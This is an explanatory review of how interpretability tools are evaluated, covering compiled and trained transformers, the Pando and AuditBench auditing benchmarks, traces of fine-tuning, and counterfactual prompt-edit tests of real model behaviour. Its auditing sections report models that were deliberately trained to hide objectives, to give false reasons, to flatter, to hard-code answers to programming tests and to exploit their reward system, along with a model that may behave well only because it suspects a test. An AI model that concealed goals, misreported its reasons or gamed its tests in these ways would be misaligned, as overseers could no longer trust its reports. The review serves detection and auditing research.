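In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test explanations without an observer, so the results don't depend on an observer's skill. Their test covers explanations that assign a numerical effect to each feature. They add up the effects by a fixed rule and compare the total with the model's output on unseen data.

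If c₁(x₁) is the effect of the first feature at its current value, and so on, the predictor is

g(x) = a + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

where the constant a sets the average level. The explanation's score is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

where f is the model's output and f̄ is its average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

Suppose a model values three unseen houses at 200, 300 and 400 thousand dollars. The explanation starts from 300, and for the first house it subtracts 50 for the small floor area and 30 for the location, giving 220. It gives 300 and 360 for the other two. The squared errors add up to 400 + 0 + 1,600 = 2,000, and the squared deviations of the model's values from their average add up to 20,000, so R² is 1 − 2,000/20,000 = 0.9.

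Selbæk and Hammer don't train a program to interpret the effects, because a flexible program could use patterns in the features that the explanation didn't describe. The explanation would then be credited for predictions based on those patterns.

They compared four methods on 13 datasets and four types of model, none of them language models. Partial dependence sets one feature to each value in turn and averages the model's outputs. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in output over many small steps in a feature's value. SHAP divides the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the features. The fourth method was LIME, described above. SHAP and LIME explain individual cases, so the researchers averaged their effects over cases with similar feature values. As a control, they shuffled the effects among each feature's values.

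| Method | R² | R² after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

The sharp drop after shuffling shows that the score depends on what the explanation claims. LIME scored low partly because it understated the sizes of effects. Its score rose to 0.76 when the researchers allowed one fitted multiplier per feature, so the general pattern of those effects was informative.

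SHAP's advantage on real data appears when features are related to one another, as they usually are. If the features are independent, adding up partial dependence effects provably gives the best possible predictor of this form. In synthetic data with independent features, SHAP was very slightly behind.

A low score can also be due to the model rather than the explanation. Suppose two independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model outputs their product. Changing one feature makes no difference on average, so both effects are zero and R² is 0. No explanation that treats the features separately could do better, even though the model follows a simple rule.

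Even this test can leak the answer if researchers build the predictor carelessly. For example, a predictor might estimate the model's output on a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. Each total is by definition the model's output minus the average output, so this just averages the model's own outputs on those cases. Invented SHAP values with the same totals would get the same score.

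## Models whose true rule is known

An explanation can predict a model's answers and still describe the wrong mechanism. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world model. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models whose rule they chose in advance. They can compile a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a program's structure, or fine-tune a language model to follow a hidden rule. Compiled programs give the most certainty about the mechanism, and fine-tuned language models are the most realistic.

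### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles a short, readable program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The programming language's operations match what a transformer can do, so an operation on each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head.

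One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "x a c x" it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model uses only two components for this. An MLP writes 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages those values over all the positions so far. The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, 14 dimensions in total, so a researcher knows exactly where each variable is stored.

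Such models look very little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they contain no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while leaving the other weights alone. The model that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. Although the training explicitly rewarded matching the original at every layer, the program no longer described the compressed network exactly.

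Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. A method that fails on them is clearly flawed, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work on a network that stores its variables less tidily.

### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 small transformers that learned their weights in training, 85 of which follow compiled programs and one a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned some of each network's components to the program's variables and ran interchange interventions during training. Each network was rewarded for matching the program's changes in output.

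Training a network so that patches inside the circuit have the right effect doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, the network's output is A + B + C, and only A belongs to the circuit. The network could learn A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Every patch to A then has the right effect, because B and C cancel, but patching B alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patched components outside the circuit during training and penalised any change in the output. They continued until, on validation data, every patch inside the circuit had the predicted effect and no patch outside it changed the output.

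The penalty still allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant. Some of these components mattered under zero ablation, which removes constants. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean their circuits are not entirely true. As with Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation.

The trained networks have much more natural weights than the compiled ones, and ACDC, a circuit search method, behaved on them more as it does on ordinary networks. ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison on a few circuits had not shown which of the two was better. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while the simpler method it improves on did badly. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training left the models with very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based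 methods struggled. Part of the ranking may therefore be due to how they trained the models.

Each network does one small task, so it has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders. The models have been more useful for testing descriptions of circuits. Khan and colleagues used them to build their benchmark for agents that explain circuits, because the source program specifies what every component does as well as which components there are.

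### Hidden rules in a language model

A chat model, unlike a network that only sorts numbers, can be asked to explain itself. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) hid rules in copies of one such model, Gemma 2 2B, and controlled what each copy would reveal about its rule.

Each rule is a decision tree that takes ten facts, uses between one and four of them, and outputs yes or no. In one setting, the model decides whether to buy a car, given its brand, price, miles per gallon and other facts. Under one possible tree, the model would buy a car with a leather interior if it costs less than $40,000, and one with a cloth interior if it costs less than $15,000. The other two settings are choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a policy.

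Zhong and colleagues trained the models on 100,000 examples each and kept those that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. There were three kinds of model:

- Some learned to answer only yes or no.
- Some learned to add a true reason, naming the facts that decided the answer.
- Some learned to add a false reason, taken from another tree that used none of the same facts.

With 20 models for each kind, each setting and each of four tree depths, this makes 720.

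In the test, GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's answers, and sometimes one tool's output on those inputs. It then proposes a rule that the model might follow. GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts correctly.

Two of the tools use gradients. The plain gradient method measures how strongly a small change to each word's embedding would shift the model's preference between yes and no. Relevance patching (RelP) refines this by changing how the calculation passes backwards through the layers. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an intermediate state to see which words that state already makes likely. The researchers also tried labelled SAE features and graphs from circuit tracing. They asked the model for its reasons by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then letting it continue.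 The table gives average accuracy.

| Information given with the examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
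| Nothing else | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

When the models told the truth, asking them worked better than any tool. When they said nothing or lied, RelP did best, and SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement over the examples alone. Each average has a margin of error of about two points.

RelP was much better at finding which facts mattered than these accuracies suggest. Without explanations, its F1 score for naming the right facts was 78%, compared with 62% from examples alone. Knowing which facts matter isn't enough to predict the answers, because a tree of depth 4 contains 15 tests, each with its own threshold or value. At that depth, RelP's accuracy was only 60.8%, compared with 57.2% from examples alone. Its advantage was larger with three examples than with ten, at about 10 points when explanations were false or missing.

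A comparison with a simple program makes the gain look smaller. The program generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, only 2.6 and 0.2 points below RelP. The program does have an advantage, because it considers only trees, while the instructions to GPT-5.1 do not mention that the rule is a tree.

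### What the tools were picking up

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues reduced each tool's output to one importance score per fact and examined what made the scores vary. Suppose one model's rule uses the car's brand and another's uses its colour. A tool is responding to the decision if it scores brand higher in the first model and colour higher in the second. Scoring brand higher in both means it is responding to the words themselves, so its scores are useless for finding the rule.

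They measured this on 80 car models, using the five facts that have only two possible values. The table gives the share of variation in the scores explained by which fact it is, then the extra share explained by the fact's value, and finally the extra share explained by whether the rule uses the fact.

| Tool | Which fact | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 2% | 56% |
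| Plain gradients | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0.2% | 2% |
| SAE features, by activation | 10% | 0.7% | 2% |
| SAE features, by gradient | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly picked up that the prompt mentioned a brand or a colour, which anyone could see from the prompt. This is the distinction between information a network represents and information it uses, now measured against a known answer. By contrast, nothing in the table explains the scores of the SAE features ranked by gradient.

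The test suits gradient methods because they produce a score for each fact, which is the form of answer the task needs. GPT-5.1 was also told in the prompt that facts with high scores were more likely to be in the rule. For SAE features, the analysis adds up the activations of features whose labels mention a fact, so a useful feature with a bad label would not count. But the SAE features' failure doesn't seem to depend on one poor choice of settings. Several other ways of selecting them scored within about two points of using the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent try 78 improvements over about 25 hours. The agent raised accuracy on the car models from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, without finding any new source of information.

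### The elicitation confounder

If an auditor uses an interpretability tool to discover a model's hidden rule, but the model would have stated the rule if asked, the tool gets credit for something a conversation could have achieved. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they prove a limit on how much a tool can add to what the conversation reveals.

Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's own explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the tool's output. Comparing the best possible predictor that has W with the best possible one that doesn't,

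0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit here is the nat. A fair coin toss carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The proof starts with someone who gives "yes" a probability q. Their best guess is the more likely answer, which is right with probability ½ + |q − ½|. If the tool's output changes q to q′, this probability rises by at most |q′ − q|, so the gain can't exceed the average change in q. By Pinsker's inequality, changing a probability by t takes at least 2t² nats of information. Averaging over all cases gives the limit.

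If a truthful explanation already determines every answer, W has nothing to add, so I is zero and so is the gain. For a true gain of 4.7 points, which is RelP's measured lead over examples alone, the tool must supply at least

2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats

per prediction. This is less than 1% of a coin toss, so a tool can be useful while revealing very little. The minimum applies when the auditor would otherwise be guessing blindly. If the auditor is certain of half the answers and guesses the rest, accuracy is 75%. An overall gain of 4.7 points then requires 9.4 points on the guessed half, which takes about 0.0088 nats on average over all predictions, twice as much.

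The limit applies to the best possible predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. The tree-voting program predicted better from the same examples, so GPT-5.1 had missed some of the information in them. A tool could help GPT-5.1 use those examples better without adding information, so the measured 4.7 points may overstate the true gain. They may also understate it, because GPT-5.1 may have missed information in RelP's scores too.

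### Auditing games

In practice, an auditor wouldn't know that a model's secret was a decision tree, or what it was about. In auditing games, which test this more open-ended task, researchers hide a behaviour in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting the system that rewarded it and had been further trained to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, with SAEs among their tools. That is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer can't play again.

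AuditBench replaces the people with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the single target with 56 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 hidden behaviours include flattery, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models readily revealed their behaviour, so the researchers then trained them not to, again in two ways. One method trained only on replies that concealed the behaviour, while the other, called KTO, also penalised replies that revealed it.

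The investigator could chat freely with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. An investigator could succeed by luck if it listed common faults, but the comparison with one that only chats controls for this. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

Chatting alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by using a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished texts for the target to continue. On models trained on documents and with the milder training against confessing, tools that use the model's activations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chatting. On models with KTO training, they did slightly worse than chatting. One of these tools, which steers the model towards honesty, reduced overall success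 to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

SAEs did help in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the chatting investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when SAE features about AI governance guided its questions, but generating varied prompts worked in 15.

A tool can also reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. For models that cheat at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the SAE showed features about programming competitions, yet the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, so a low success rate doesn't show that the tool's output lacked the information. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests a tool that may narrow this gap, a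 language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three tasks where a model concealed information, this tool matched or beat the best method that had no access to activations.

Zhong and colleagues object that games like these don't control what the model will say about itself and don't limit the number of questions. An investigator who can ask enough questions may learn the secret just by talking to the model, so it is hard to tell how much the tool helped. Pando controls both, but its task is much more artificial.

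### Traces of fine-tuning

Interpretability tools may also find a hidden behaviour too easily, because the training that installed it left unusual traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 fine-tuned models and the models they came from on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each pair, they averaged the difference in activations on the first few tokens.

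The average difference nevertheless revealed what the model had learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When it was added to the activations as the model wrote, the model gave baking instructions in reply to unrelated requests. An investigator based on GPT-5 that received these results and could send five prompts identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts but without the results, it did so for 39%.

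Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always representing the topic of cakes. To test this, they took the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then reset the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction to the original model's values. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, almost any such replacement did some damage, so the result on ordinary text is unclear.

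Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. A tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore depend on a trace that naturally acquired behaviour wouldn't leave. The method also needs the original model for comparison, which an auditor may not have.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, even when that text made up only one part in eleven. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Some of the reduction might therefore have come from the behaviour being weaker rather than more natural.

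### How the training recipe changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these possibilities by making models that show the same behaviour about equally often. They used seven training methods to make 61 small models believe false facts about cakes, prefer Italian food, or bring up submarines in military discussions. They then tried to uncover the behaviours with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refined version of the logit lens.

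The recipe mattered a great deal, but the ranking of recipes from easiest to hardest changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in unrelated data, which Minder and colleagues had recommended, clearly lowered the activation oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, clearly raised it in two, and made little difference in four. Shuffling the training data had only a small effect, so the differences between recipes are unlikely to be random noise.

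Two training recipes that were more realistic did tend to make the behaviour harder to find. One altered part of the model's original training data, so that it learned the behaviour along with everything else. The other trained a fresh model of a different type on the first model's conversations. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models trained on another model's conversations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the second model learns from fairly natural conversations, so it doesn't pick up traces left by the peculiar style of the original training data.

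AuditBench shows a similar dependence at a larger scale. Averaged over tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and with KTO.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's car models that give no explanations. The models' chat quality had fallen by about 14%, and a language model could tell their reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original model's about three times out of four. Retraining all 80 to follow the same rules by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, repaired most of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality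 had recovered most, so the damage may partly explain its poor result in Pando. This correlation doesn't show that the logit lens would beat examples alone on undamaged models.

They also found that individual Pando scores are unstable. When they ran the RelP investigator five times on one model with a rule of depth 3, it proposed a substantially different rule nearly every time, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. But even if every model varied this much, the 240-model average in each column of Pando's results would typically move by only about one point.

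Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in a model that answers medical questions. The models that better preserved the original's abilities were not consistently harder or easier to audit. Among models with the racial bias, the bias showed up more clearly in a version of the logit lens when the model had kept more of its medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but among models with the bias about sex, it showed up less clearly when chat quality was better (−0.40). The researchers also advise against mixing in chat data by default, because in all six of their comparisons it made the models' reasoning less like the original's.

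Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing a tool on models built with several recipes and matched for the strength of the behaviour, to show whether the tool depends on marks left by one recipe. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is still unclear whether uplift on planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arose naturally.

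## Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers who plant a behaviour know its cause, but the training that planted it may also have made it unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody intended. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, then edits the prompt and runs the model again to learn what caused the behaviour.

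### From an odd answer to a tested claim

One odd behaviour appeared when a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters max and min to a and b, with the rest of the code unchanged, reduced the mistake to 1 of 30 responses.

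CHIVE starts by collecting 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them, flags anything unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. An agent based on the same model then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, another model applies the fixed question to 30 new responses. These are some of the results for randomNum:

| Edit | Responses that misstate the range |
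|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest a lower and an upper limit, and that this suggestion outweighs the arithmetic, which Gemma had traced correctly step by step. The explanation is convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as ground truth because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They score tools only on the measured results of the edits.

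Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one. Edits that fall between the thresholds are left out, such as renaming the parameters to "upper" and "lower", which changed the rate by 30 points. The thresholds are far apart because the measurements are noisy. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so a single threshold at 30 would mislabel many borderline edits.

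The false claims are plausible, since each is a hypothesis the agent chose to test. The researchers removed claims if the mechanism was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result didn't recur when another agent repeated the edit. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Restoring the discarded claims did not change the main result.

### Three ways to read activations

A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, it had only the transcript. In the other conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times.

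An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that developers have trained to answer questions about activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each of these the researcher adds an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

*Activation Oracles* describes training an oracle on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to guess the words before or after the activations. The oracle can then answer questions unlike these. When tested on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

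A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without being asked a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and after training, the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

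Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often make false statements about the text, though usually on the right theme. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Training begins with summaries written by Claude, so the style and content of the descriptions may partly reflect Claude's guesses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA that started from implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible.

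The third tool was a sparse autoencoder. At each token the predictor chose, it saw the 15 most active features with their labels.

### No gain over reading the transcript

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results on Gemma for predictors from three developers.

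| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. With Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the tools also gave no gain on a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Changing the limit on tool calls or on tokens per call changed the AUROC for Gemma by −0.012 to +0.004 relative to the baseline, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

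Predictors could read activations but not change them. Each claim's label is the result of editing the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result, and one that could patch or steer activations would come close to doing the same. This rule is reasonable for a prediction test, but it excludes the methods that give the most direct evidence about causes. The result therefore counts against finding causes by reading activations, but leaves open how much a researcher could learn by intervening on them.

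### Causes and effects without the link between them

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Nothing in the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. The lower estimate was more accurate, since the edit didn't change Gemma's recommendation.

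In another case the NLA made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set when they stream on Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. With only the transcript, the predictor noticed that the name appeared nowhere else, and its estimate was 0.56. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers. With those descriptions, the predictor concluded that the default setting was irrelevant and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

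Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their outputs describe the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. They checked this for the NLA, using 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour. A language model searched the outputs for any explicit statement that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 claims, or 0.6%. Searching every token in the transcripts raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the predictor's choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

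The NLA's outputs often contained weaker clues, giving some support to the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, these clues distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all the useful information in them was already in the transcript.

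When a tool changed Opus 4.8's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. This may be because Opus 4.8 treated the absence of a stated link as evidence that there was none, which would be a mistake, since the tools' outputs almost never state such links.

### Why planted behaviour is easier

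The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, where the behaviour is planted. For example, a model with a secret word represents that word even when the conversation never mentions it. An investigator can look at the activations where the model's reply begins and pick out concepts that are not in the prompt. This strategy is well suited to finding the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind.

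For randomNum, a tool that reports the names "max" and "min" in the prompt and the wrong range in the answer adds nothing, because the investigator can already see both. The investigator needs to know which of the many visible details caused the wrong range.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in their auditing game. The model had learned to exploit known faults in the system that rewarded it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. NLAs helped investigators discover that the model had learned about these faults, even when they had no access to its training data. SAEs did not reliably help them discover this. However, NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the investigators found.

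### How much the result leaves open

Some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them, so the best possible score is unknown. There is some evidence that it is higher than Opus 4.8's score from reading the transcript. The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and these models beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC on the unfiltered claims. A tool could therefore still improve on Opus 4.8's predictions, at least on that set, although the demonstrated room for improvement is small.

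Better prompting seems an unlikely remedy. The researchers revised the predictor's instructions by hand, then let Claude Fable 5 adjust the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but neither helped. Better tools are a more plausible remedy. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies weaknesses in the oracles' training data and proposes feeding them activations from several layers at once. It also notes that an oracle may appear to read the model's state when it has only reconstructed the surrounding text and answered from that. A predictor that already has the transcript would gain nothing from such an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues trained further oracles for Qwen3-8B on additional data, but these were no better than the original. They suggest training tools on CHIVE's own experiments. They also consider that activations may not contain the causal link, in which case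 a tool would need access to the model's weights or circuits.

A comment on the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* raises the possibility that many of the behaviours may be simple habits picked up from correlations in the training data. When Qwen3-8B chose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's fame. After the show moved from first place to last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position in the list mattered more than its fame. If lists in the training data tend to begin with the best show, the model might follow that pattern without any intermediate step that a tool could report.

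Another defence of the tools is that researchers use them to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test. Karvonen and colleagues respond with four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. The cause was among the first three in 74 of 80 attempts. They conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is rarely the hard part, and that choosing between hypotheses matters more.

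Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. The answer is also more persuasive where guesses are quick to test. An investigator who can edit a prompt can check a hundred guesses, but one who must search training data or design a new experiment for each guess would value a tool that ranked the right one first. The researchers accept that tools can help with scanning many transcripts and generating ideas about planted behaviour.

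### What the same data can teach a model

The Qwen models that learned to predict the effects of edits also improved on a task they had not been trained on. Each model was given one of its own answers to a question with a planted hint and predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer. On questions about whether someone had behaved badly, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every time before training. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't.

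This does not necessarily mean that the model had learned to observe itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. By contrast, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that models generally learned to describe their own features, internal causes and sensitivity to particular words better than other models did, even when the other model was much more capable. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern of its behaviour, which takes more data when the behaviours are diverse.

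Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which misled strong observers. Before training, the models' explanations did not improve observers' predictions, whereas Mayne and colleagues measured gains. Their study covered decisions based on short lists of facts, while CHIVE covers mistakes and oddities in long conversations.

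### Claims that nothing else can check

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by making the edit and observing the result. Karvonen and colleagues regard the test as a proxy for cases where no other method can check the answer. Interpretability is most valuable in those cases, but nobody can measure how often a tool is right there. The best available substitute is a set of questions of the same form with known answers. Success on these would justify more trust in the tool elsewhere, and failure is a bad sign for the harder cases.

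How much this result counts against interpretability tools depends on how similar other cases are to the ones tested. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, wrote in the forum discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that the test was fair and had lowered his opinion of the tools, but that he had never expected them to be most useful in this setting. CHIVE's behaviours depend on details that an investigator can edit, and Marks expects more from interpretability where such editing is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone only because it suspects a test. Researchers could check this by making the scenario more realistic, but it is very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model has the chance to kill.

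In its system cards, the reports it publishes on tests of new models, Anthropic makes claims about models suspecting that they are being tested. Such a claim can include both that the model represented the situation as a test and that it behaved well because of this. CHIVE's result bears mainly on the second, causal claim, since the tools could usually describe what was present but not what depended on it.

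Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer the most detailed validation of the claim about representation. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
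- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The steering result is partly circular. The researchers added a direction that represents being tested and then found that the NLA mentioned tests. This shows that the NLA can read that direction, but not that the model normally believes it is being tested. The other two comparisons don't have this problem, but realistic and artificial prompts also differ in their text. An NLA that only described the prompt's style might produce a similar pattern, though the researchers tried to exclude such descriptions when they graded the outputs.

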